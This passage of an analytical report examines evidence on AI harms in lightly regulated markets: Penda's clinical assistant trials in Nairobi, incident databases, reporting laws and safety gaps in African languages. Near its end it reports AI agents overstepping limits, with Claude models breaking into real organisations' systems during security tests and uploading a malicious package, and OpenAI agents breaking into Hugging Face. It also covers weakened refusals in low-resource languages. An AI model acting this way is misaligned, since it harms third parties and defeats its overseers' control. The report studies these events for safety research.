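Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 60% of patients never answered. Patient satisfaction is also a poor sign of good care. Patients who the reviewers thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

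The later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients much more closely. It enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% cut to an 8% rise.

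Clinicians without the tool did slightly better in the raw figures, but those with it did better in the adjusted estimate. Both results can be correct if more of the tool's patients attended clinics where failures were common. Suppose the failure rate at clinic A is 4% without the tool and 3% with it, and at clinic B it is 1% without and 0.75% with. If three-quarters of the tool's patients attend clinic A but only one-quarter of the others do, the overall rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without, although the tool helped at both clinics. Patients in the trial were unevenly spread in this way, with one clinic supplying 23% of the tool's patients and 9% of the others. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but Michigan Public's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures leaves out that the actual count was higher with the tool.

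Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. Yet the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model. The tool very probably improves notes and may save a little money. Any health benefit is modest, at most about 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

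### Harmful advice

Before rebuilding the tool, Penda's own staff had audited 100 of the earlier version's responses. They could assess 99 and judged none unsafe, which gave the company confidence to continue. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, later had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians were still using that version. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. If that rate had applied to Penda's sample, the chance of finding none would have been:

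(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one in 3,000, so bad luck cannot explain the difference. The reviewers may have applied different standards, or the tool may have changed between the two reviews. Two Penda staff who led the study with OpenAI, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, also co-wrote this less favorable review.

Clinicians were supposed to catch bad advice, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. The health workers in Kano were no better at screening the model's advice. They followed about a third of its recommendations and did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

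The rebuilt version seems safer, though nobody has compared the two directly. In the trial, the expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 716. By then, the more common problem was probably that clinicians ignored good advice. False reassurance is another danger. In the study with OpenAI, reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a fifth of the visits where the model's final rating of the diagnosis was green.

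### Harms too rare for the studies to detect

Korom and colleagues reported no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. They relied on 12 safety reports from Penda's staff, seven of them from the group with the tool. When nobody observes any harm in n visits, a standard rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 20,589 visits, that limit is about one in 6,900. A study of this size could therefore miss a fatal flaw that appears once in 7,000 visits. Across 400,000 visits a year, such a flaw would kill about 57 people. For the 4,693 patients in the trial, the limit is about one in 1,600, or about 250 deaths a year.

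Even those limits assume that someone would recognise each harm. If a clinician sees a green tick and sends home a child with meningitis, no reviewer can know whether the clinician would have caught it without the tool. The only way to detect such harms is to compare rates between groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates that average p, a trial needs roughly:

patients per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

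About 0.4% of the trial's control group died or went to hospital. Detecting an increase to 0.5%, with an average rate (p) of 0.0045 and a difference (d) of 0.001, would take about 72,000 patients per group, or 143,000 in all. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's leaders, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. Penda records that many visits in about four months, so the obstacle is the cost of enrolling and following up patients. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial but decided against it.

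The two studies also could not have found slow harms, such as clinicians losing skills after relying on the tool for years, because follow-up lasted two weeks at most. Early signs suggest that clinicians were instead learning from the tool, or at least learning to write notes that it would not mark red. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of some part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%.

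### Consent, oversight and who gains

A Kenyan ethics committee, the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County approved the study with OpenAI, and the national science commission licensed it. Patients had signed Penda's general form, which allows research on their data after Penda removes their names. The committee decided that patients did not need to consent separately to this study, because Penda was introducing the tool anyway. In the trial, however, patients gave written consent after learning that AI would assist the clinician, and an independent board monitored their safety.

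No regulator examined the product itself. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The research was closely supervised, but the same tool could have gone into use without a study.

Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software had logged several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, that called for closer examination of the heart and lungs. Withholding the tool from half the clinicians was defensible because nobody yet knew whether it helped. Penda could still have had a doctor watch the hidden alerts for emergencies, although that would have made the two groups harder to compare.

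OpenAI paid for the first study, took part in the analysis and employed seven of its 18 authors. The company gained a published success in a real health service, which it now offers to other providers as a template. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Korom and Kiptinness hold stock options in Penda. Patients in Nairobi benefit if the advice improves their care, which is still uncertain. Other researchers should benefit because the trial team has promised to deposit anonymised notes, alerts and outcomes in a public repository.

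### What the evidence is worth elsewhere

Random assignment makes the AI's effects clearer here than in any of the earlier cases. Korom and colleagues knew of no previous study of a language model advising clinicians during live care, although designers of older medical software had struggled for decades with clinicians ignoring alerts.

It is harder to say how well the results apply to other clinics. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier set of automatic reminders had helped raise its compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A rural clinic might benefit more, because its staff make more mistakes for the tool to catch, or less, because they record too little for it to check. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o, but clinicians can still ignore it.

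Penda acted quickly on the evidence, redesigning the tool twice and submitting it to a trial that could have embarrassed the company. Others moved ahead before the full results were public. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026). By then the favourable study was public, but the review that found harmful advice and the trial that found no clear benefit to patients were not. The foundation may have known more, since the trial it funded had been submitted to a journal the month before. In March the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu warned against "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026).

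Cullinan (2026) notes in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* that the partners call the programme a pilot. It is large enough to answer the question that the Nairobi trial could not. If 1,000 clinics used the same tool and each followed up 150 patients, half of them seen without the tool, the programme would have data on 150,000 people.

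## Whether incident databases and reporting laws reach these markets

Few companies test their own AI products as carefully as Penda did. When an AI system harms someone in a lightly regulated market, people in other countries usually hear of it only if a journalist, union or court makes it public. If someone then adds the case to a database of AI incidents, researchers can compare it with similar ones. Some laws require companies to report harms, but so far these laws mostly protect people in Europe or apply to a few large American developers.

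### How three databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in a news article they happened to read. Editors then apply a five-part test, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The test requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, a harm or near miss, and at least one adequate source. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not verify every claim, so an entry may record only an allegation.

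The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition. Language models then sort them into incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Of about 1,000 events a day, between 10 and 30 are classified as incidents or hazards.

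In AIM, an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. This is one reason AIM is so much larger than the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, AIM had 9,218 incidents, not counting hazards, and the AI Incident Database had 1,460.

The third database, AIAAIC, stands for "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case. Because the database accepts controversies as well as incidents, it includes cases where the harm is open to dispute, such as OpenAI's use of YouTube videos as training data.

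All three databases depend heavily on press coverage. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the two volunteer-fed databases in May 2024. Six named submitters and those listed as "Anonymous" accounted for 70% of cases in the AI Incident Database. Its most frequent sources were American and British outlets, led by *The Guardian*. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of cases concerned the United States and 2.3% concerned India, the world's most populous country. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that wealthy countries and English-language reporting are probably over-represented, and warn researchers not to conclude from a lack of records that no harm occurred.

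### Africa's share of the records

Iradukunda calculated that African countries accounted for about 4.2% of the records in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 1.3% of those in AIM. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, roughly 18% of the world's population, so it is under-represented about fourfold in the AI Incident Database and fourteenfold in AIM.

Population is a poor stand-in for exposure, however. A region's share of the records depends on the same three quantities as a raw count:

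share of records = share of exposure × relative harm per use × relative chance of recording

The last two terms compare the region with the world average. Suppose Africans accounted for 6% of the world's AI use and suffered an average amount of harm per use. The AI Incident Database would then be recording African harms at about 70% of the average rate, a much smaller gap than the population figures suggest. Nobody has measured Africa's share of AI use, and it must differ by product. Phone lending spread unusually early in Kenya, so Kenya's share of the world's exposure to automated credit scoring was probably high. Use is also the wrong measure for some harms, because a person can be the target of a deepfake without ever using AI.

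The difference between the two databases is easier to interpret. Both cover the same continent over the same period, so their methods must explain most of why one percentage is three times the other. Iradukunda notes that the AI Incident Database deliberately scans African news and fact-checking services. AIM's four-day rule may also inflate the counts for countries where the press returns to a story for weeks, because each return can create a new entry. AIM probably still has the larger number of African incidents. Applying the two percentages to the totals above gives about 120 in AIM and 60 in the AI Incident Database, though some of the 120 will be duplicates.

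Most of the African cases involve deepfakes, scams and other harms that spread through public information. Iradukunda suspects this is because such harms are easier to discover than those inside institutions. People outside a lender can't examine its loan refusals the way a fact-checker can examine a widely seen fake video.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. If each filter lets through a certain share of the harms that reach it, then:

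share recorded = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If 80% of harms pass each filter, 26% reach the database. If 50% pass each one, fewer than 2% reach it. Moderate disadvantages at every stage can therefore make one country's harms seventeen times less likely to appear than another's.

The table shows how the filters apply to two cases: the Uber lockouts in India, and a hypothetical case from Mengesha and colleagues in which a credit model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes.

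| Filter | Uber lockouts in India | Biased credit model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | A driver cannot log in and loses work | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure | The app asks for a selfie, so drivers suspect the face check | A refusal looks the same whatever caused it |
| Recording: evidence exists and survives | Drivers and their union describe the lockouts publicly | The lender holds the data and eventually replaces the model |
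| Disclosure: the evidence reaches someone who reports it | A union leader takes up a driver's case on Twitter, and a news site covers it | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | The articles are online and in English | There is no article to find |
| Scope: the case fits the database's definition | An unjustified account suspension can count as harm | A study of the pattern may count only as an "issue" |

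The second filter requires only that someone suspect AI was involved, which is a lower standard than showing that AI caused the harm. In the Indian case, one of the three reports in the database's entry is The News Minute's *Hyderabad driver says Uber app locked him out after shaving head* (2021). Uber disputed the driver's explanation, and the entry's title includes the word "allegedly". The same article quotes the union leader's claim that thousands of drivers had the problem. The database has one incident however many drivers were affected, so counting entries would not show the scale of the problem.

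The credit model's bias would probably not get past the first filter. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants from most postcodes but only 45% of equally reliable applicants from one district. Of every 100 applicants from that district, 40 would have been refused anywhere and another 15 are refused because of their address. None of the 55 can tell which group they are in. A researcher could find the bias by comparing thousands of applications, but would need the lender's records, which are hard to obtain even with a regulator's help.

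Even when someone finds bias, it may not be recorded as an incident. The AI Incident Database classifies aggregate studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events as "issues", which it keeps separate from incidents. This rule is reasonable for a catalogue of events, but it favours harms that happen to a named person on a known day. Other findings are never published. Auditors documented faults in a child-welfare model in Latin America, but the institutions that commissioned the study withheld it. Some harms may never be linked to AI at all. Many Indian gig workers had never heard the term "AI", and a complaint that doesn't mention it is unlikely to become a news story that AIM tags as AI-related.

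### Estimating harm and exposure separately

No database can list every harm, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of entries only as a minimum. They begin with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. For the lockouts, the question might be how many genuine Uber drivers in India who take face checks lose access to their accounts each year.

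The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two consecutive periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as a regulator's crash records, followed by estimates built from several partial sources, and then a range suggested by experts. The trends in exposure and in harm per use together determine the category.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
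| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, u, and assumes a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A computer then draws many random values from those ranges and counts how often each category results.

The method sometimes gives no answer. The analyst abstains if experts cannot agree, or if their plausible range is wider than a hundredfold. The result is also "unclassifiable" if the trends are too uncertain to tell apart. Any random draw in which exposure or harm per use changes by less than about 5% counts towards that result. The software that searches the AI Incident Database does not report a trend if it finds fewer than three matching incidents in either period.

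These rules would exclude most questions about lightly regulated markets. Sixty African incidents in six and a half years is about nine a year, spread over dozens of countries and many kinds of harm, so a question about one product in one country will rarely have three matches a year. The most common African cases are also attacks, which the method handles badly because attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify deepfake scams and found them unclassifiable.

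Good records of harm are not enough either. São Paulo's police records could not show whether each Uber trip had become more dangerous, because Uber kept its monthly ride figures private. There is only one survey of the lockouts in India, and measuring a trend requires data from at least two periods.

The team's example with the best data also has a weakness. American regulators recorded 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gave a 91% probability that the trend was "mitigating". But in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. The rule change could explain part of the decline but is unlikely to explain all of it, since companies would have had to leave out about 740 crashes in 2025 for the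 rate to have stayed at 9.4. The method assumes that people keep recording harms in the same way, and a change in the rules breaks that assumption even where reporting is mandatory.

### What the law requires companies to report

Four legal duties deal specifically with AI incidents. The table gives their main terms and when they start to matter in practice.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start | Harm outside the territory |
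| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | Arguably covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 | Possibly covered, if severe enough |
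| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | January 2027 | Possibly covered, if severe enough |

Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. The rules for high-risk uses like this were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for this group as 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the sections of the Act that regulate high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has little to apply to until those sections take effect.

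The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, property, or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination by postcode could count as such a breach if it amounted to unlawful ethnic discrimination, but a family skipping meals to repay a legal loan probably would not count as a serious incident.

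The Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Kenyan company with customers in Germany must therefore comply, but a German company's scoring model used only in Kenya is not on the EU market. Even when a provider sells the same system in both places, Article 73 requires it to report incidents to the member state where they occurred, so there is no member state to receive a report of an incident in Nairobi.

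Article 55 may reach further, because it does not limit where the incident happens. If advice from one of the most capable general-purpose models contributed to a patient's death in Nairobi, the model's developer might have to tell the AI Office. But the developer would first have to find out, and the clinic has no duty under the Act to inform it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

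European reports do not automatically warn anyone else either. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning for the authorities as one purpose of Article 73. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different bodies and that nobody is obliged to combine or publish them. A regulator in Nairobi or Delhi would have to learn of them some other way.

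The American laws are even narrower. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that EU law required the notification but might not cover the next such case. A threshold that can exclude a break-in at a well-known company would also exclude wrongly refused loans.

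In September 2026, AI companies in the United States still had no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October a White House task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes plans for a process through which AI laboratories would tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Lenders, clinics and taxi platforms abroad are unlikely to report through a process designed for laboratories.

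American securities law requires listed companies, including many that operate in lightly regulated markets, to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of technical failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Google's parent company disclosed no risk of that type before or afterwards. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Harms in small markets are especially unlikely to appear in filings, because they rarely affect a large company's profits.

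### Duties and proposals in other countries

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. That may be too sweeping, since a 2024 review by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed China, Brazil and Canada alongside the EU as having enacted or proposed mandatory reporting. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* adds that only China's rules provided for reports from the public. Members of the public are best placed to notice a bad loan decision or a lockout, so a system that takes reports only from companies will miss many such harms.

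Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, reviewed India's rules on telecoms, cybersecurity and personal data, and found that they covered attacks and data breaches but not an AI system that works badly. For example, if a phone company's spam filter blocked legitimate messages, the company would not have to report it, because there was no attack or data breach. Agarwal and Nene, one of whom works for India's telecoms department, propose mandatory reports of high-risk AI failures and an existing government body to collect them. They also consider the EU's threshold of "serious and irreversible" disruption too high, because a network could serve some customers worse for months without reaching it.

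They recommend adding such duties to the rules of each industry, which seems more practical for most countries than waiting for a general AI law. Kenya's central bank, for instance, already licenses digital lenders and could ask them to report scoring errors that affect many borrowers. But the duty would have the same gaps as the licensing system.

Iradukunda describes the monitoring of AI harms in Africa as severely underdeveloped. She asks governments to set up national monitoring and share what they learn with other countries, for example through agreements with the EU's AI Office or national AI safety institutes.

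### Complaints, unions, courts and the press

Until reporting is mandatory, others have to gather the evidence. In many countries, regulators' complaint lines are the nearest thing to mandatory reporting, and they can reach people whom no journalist will interview. But the number of complaints follows publicity, as it did when India's central bank told borrowers where to complain about loan apps. People who complain can also seldom explain why something happened to them. Someone refused a loan, for example, cannot tell whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

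A union can combine many members' experiences, which helps most with detecting failures and identifying their causes. A locked-out driver may blame a haircut, but if fifty drivers were all locked out at dusk, the lighting is a more likely cause. The union in Telangana that began counting lockouts after a journalist's survey could find such patterns, though drivers with a grievance are the most likely to answer. It could correct for this by choosing a sample of members in advance and recording those who had no trouble.

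Courts can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. The Manjang case in Britain produced an account of all 43 of one courier's face checks, which a survey could not have done. But courts are slow and expensive. The Ethiopian claimants suing Meta in Nairobi waited more than two years for a ruling that their case could proceed. Settlements can also end a case before anyone tests the evidence, as happened in Manjang's.

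The databases depend most on local journalists, because a harm needs a published source to be included. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to use specialised or local sources with unique facts, and to search in languages other than English when they can. Fact-checkers in Africa provide some of the missing coverage, but they mostly cover false information, and no comparable profession checks credit scores or account suspensions.

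Recording an incident in a database may still not lead to a fix. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found that only 5.8% of those added since editors began tracking official responses had received one. They found tentative evidence that organisations got fuller responses than individual users. Press reports also tend to lack the technical detail that engineers need to avoid repeating a mistake. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, a 2022 study that drew 24 detailed sources of risk from reports on the Tempe crash, which was possible because public investigators had published their findings. GovAI and CSET both want independent investigations of AI incidents, which would do more for prevention than collecting more press reports.

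### When more reports only mean more reporting

Proposals to widen coverage deserve support, but they will make the figures harder to interpret for a while. Suppose 1,000 people in a country suffer a certain harm each year and 2% of the cases reach a database. If funders train local reporters and the share rises to 6%, the count goes from 20 to 60 even though the harm hasn't changed. A newspaper could accurately report that recorded incidents had tripled, and a regulator might blame a product that had become no more dangerous.

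Changes in news coverage have a similar effect. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage has shifted among them. Those shifts measure what editors consider newsworthy, which may not match what is hurting people.

One remedy is for databases to label the cases that come from a newly funded project. Researchers can then leave those cases out when comparing this year with last year, and include them when looking for kinds of harm that nobody had noticed.

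Overlapping lists can also show how much is missing. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture, which estimates a total from two incomplete lists:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Suppose a drivers' union records 200 wrongful lockouts in a city, a labour office receives 150 complaints about such lockouts, and 30 drivers appear on both lists. The union has recorded 30 of the labour office's 150 cases, or one in five. If it records other lockouts at the same rate, its 200 cases are a fifth of the total, which would be about 1,000. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not affect a driver's chance of being on the other. If the union helps its members to complain, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

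That problem rules out a simple comparison of the existing AI databases, because they draw on many of the same news articles and will all miss a harm that no newspaper covered. Comparing a union's list with a regulator's complaints would be much more useful. But researchers would need to match individual people across the two, and workers who fear losing their accounts may not want their names on either.

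## What these harms can and cannot say about more capable AI

Most of the systems in the earlier cases did one narrow job, such as scoring borrowers or matching faces. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can write software, advise clinicians and work on a task for hours without supervision. A harm from a loan app in Nairobi is evidence about a frontier model only if the app and the model share whatever caused the harm.

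### Why some researchers expect a warning

One reason to treat these harms as a warning is Iradukunda's point that people in Africa use the same models as people elsewhere. She adds that violent groups in Africa have already got past the safeguards of widely available models and may share what they learn with allies abroad. She wants governments to exchange reports through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies in which Kenya takes part.

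Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider systems that could match or outperform people at economically valuable work. They expect such systems to do disproportionate damage in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour. They list dangers including lost export work, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships and, if developers cannot control what the systems pursue, mass deaths. Even if these countries are more vulnerable to advanced AI, its failures will not necessarily appear there first, because a laboratory elsewhere could discover them earlier.

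Some researchers treat small failures, such as a program that wins a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well, as a sign of larger ones. They reason that a far more capable system with an equally faulty goal could do far more damage, for instance by resisting attempts to shut it down. Treating harms from early market deployments as a warning would require the same inference from weak systems to strong ones, but the evidence for that inference here comes from experiments, not from markets.

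### Safety training in African languages

Research on Iradukunda's own example, languages with little training data, best supports her argument. Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, confirms that this training often carries over poorly to these languages. According to *LSR* (2026), health, legal and government services in Nigeria and Ghana already use frontier systems that nobody has tested for safety in the languages their users speak.

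*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. A language model drafted scenarios set in particular African countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each, and native speakers checked the drafts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 2,500 answers from each of ten models, including these four.

| Model | Safety score, African languages | Safety score, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
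| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model from Meta. The judge belongs to the same OpenAI family as the top scorer and may have scored it too generously, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold difference. The language problem therefore seems small in at least one of the better models, but a startup or clinic on a tight budget may well use a weaker one.

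Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. If it answers a harmful request in garbled Hausa, the answer does not help the user, and a simple count may record it as a refusal. Azime and colleagues found many such answers. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, found that refusal rates could not distinguish a well-trained model from one too weak in the language to comply. A model that is safe only because its Hausa is bad will become more dangerous as its Hausa improves, unless its safety training improves too. In the table the two rise together, which is reassuring but not guaranteed.

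*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the pattern of activity inside models that accompanies a refusal in English. For harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most model-language combinations. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests without connecting it to their safety training. However, a model with a weak signal could still refuse by some other internal route. These measurements also require a model's weights, so the result may not apply to the closed models that score best.

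Government testers found smaller gaps between English and other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by institutes from Singapore, Kenya and seven other members of the International Network, which covered two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English results. On privacy, they were weaker in English than in several other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of harm, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. The institutes ran most tests only once.

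Language mattered even less when the institutes tested models as agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in nine languages. One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but the detailed results showed no consistent pattern. Each model attempted 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the test could have missed modest differences. The pass rates also understate safety, because an agent failed if it was unable to complete a harmless task.

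Agents fail often enough in English that we don't need results in Kiswahili to be warned. But these results are getting old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the agent exercise to July 2025 and finds no later joint test published by the network.

### Why most of the cases are weak evidence about frontier models

Of the six cases, only the clinical assistant in Nairobi used a general-purpose language model. Much of the harm in the others came from business decisions that would have been dangerous with any software. Lenders copied borrowers' contacts. Uber let anonymous passengers pay cash, and it put one person in a test car instead of two. A company could make the same decisions with a better model, but they are weak evidence of how the model itself behaves.

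Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, trace many AI harms to inequality and to who has the power to complain. They point out that the same harms reach marginalised people in rich countries, citing commercial algorithms for allocating healthcare in the United States that cut the number of Black patients identified for necessary care by more than half. They also argue that the main AI risks facing the Global South today have less to do with system failures than with long-standing exclusion and exploitation. If they are right, most harms in these markets are valuable evidence about how companies treat people with little power, but do not help predict what an unusually capable model will do.

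Frontier models also often launch in many countries at once. If people everywhere use the same models, as Iradukunda assumes, a failure in one country is more likely to occur in others. But this also weakens the claim that failures will appear first in lightly regulated markets. If a model launches in Kenya and Germany on the same day, Kenyans have no earlier chance to discover its faults.

Users in lightly regulated markets could still meet some faults first, because exposure depends on how people use a model as well as when it launches. People in northern Nigeria will probably notice a model's weakness in Hausa long before anyone in Berlin does. Products built on a frontier model can also start in one place, as Penda's assistant did. The case for treating these markets as an early warning is therefore reasonable for particular languages and uses, but much weaker for frontier models in general.

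### The test incidents of 2026

Some of the clearest signs of AI agents ignoring their limits came from tests run by developers and a government institute. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and said a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. Few of those transcripts can have involved the same opportunity, so four in 481 million does not measure how often models misbehave when they have the chance.

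In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it investigated. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models pursued the task recklessly and were biased in how they read evidence that their surroundings were real.

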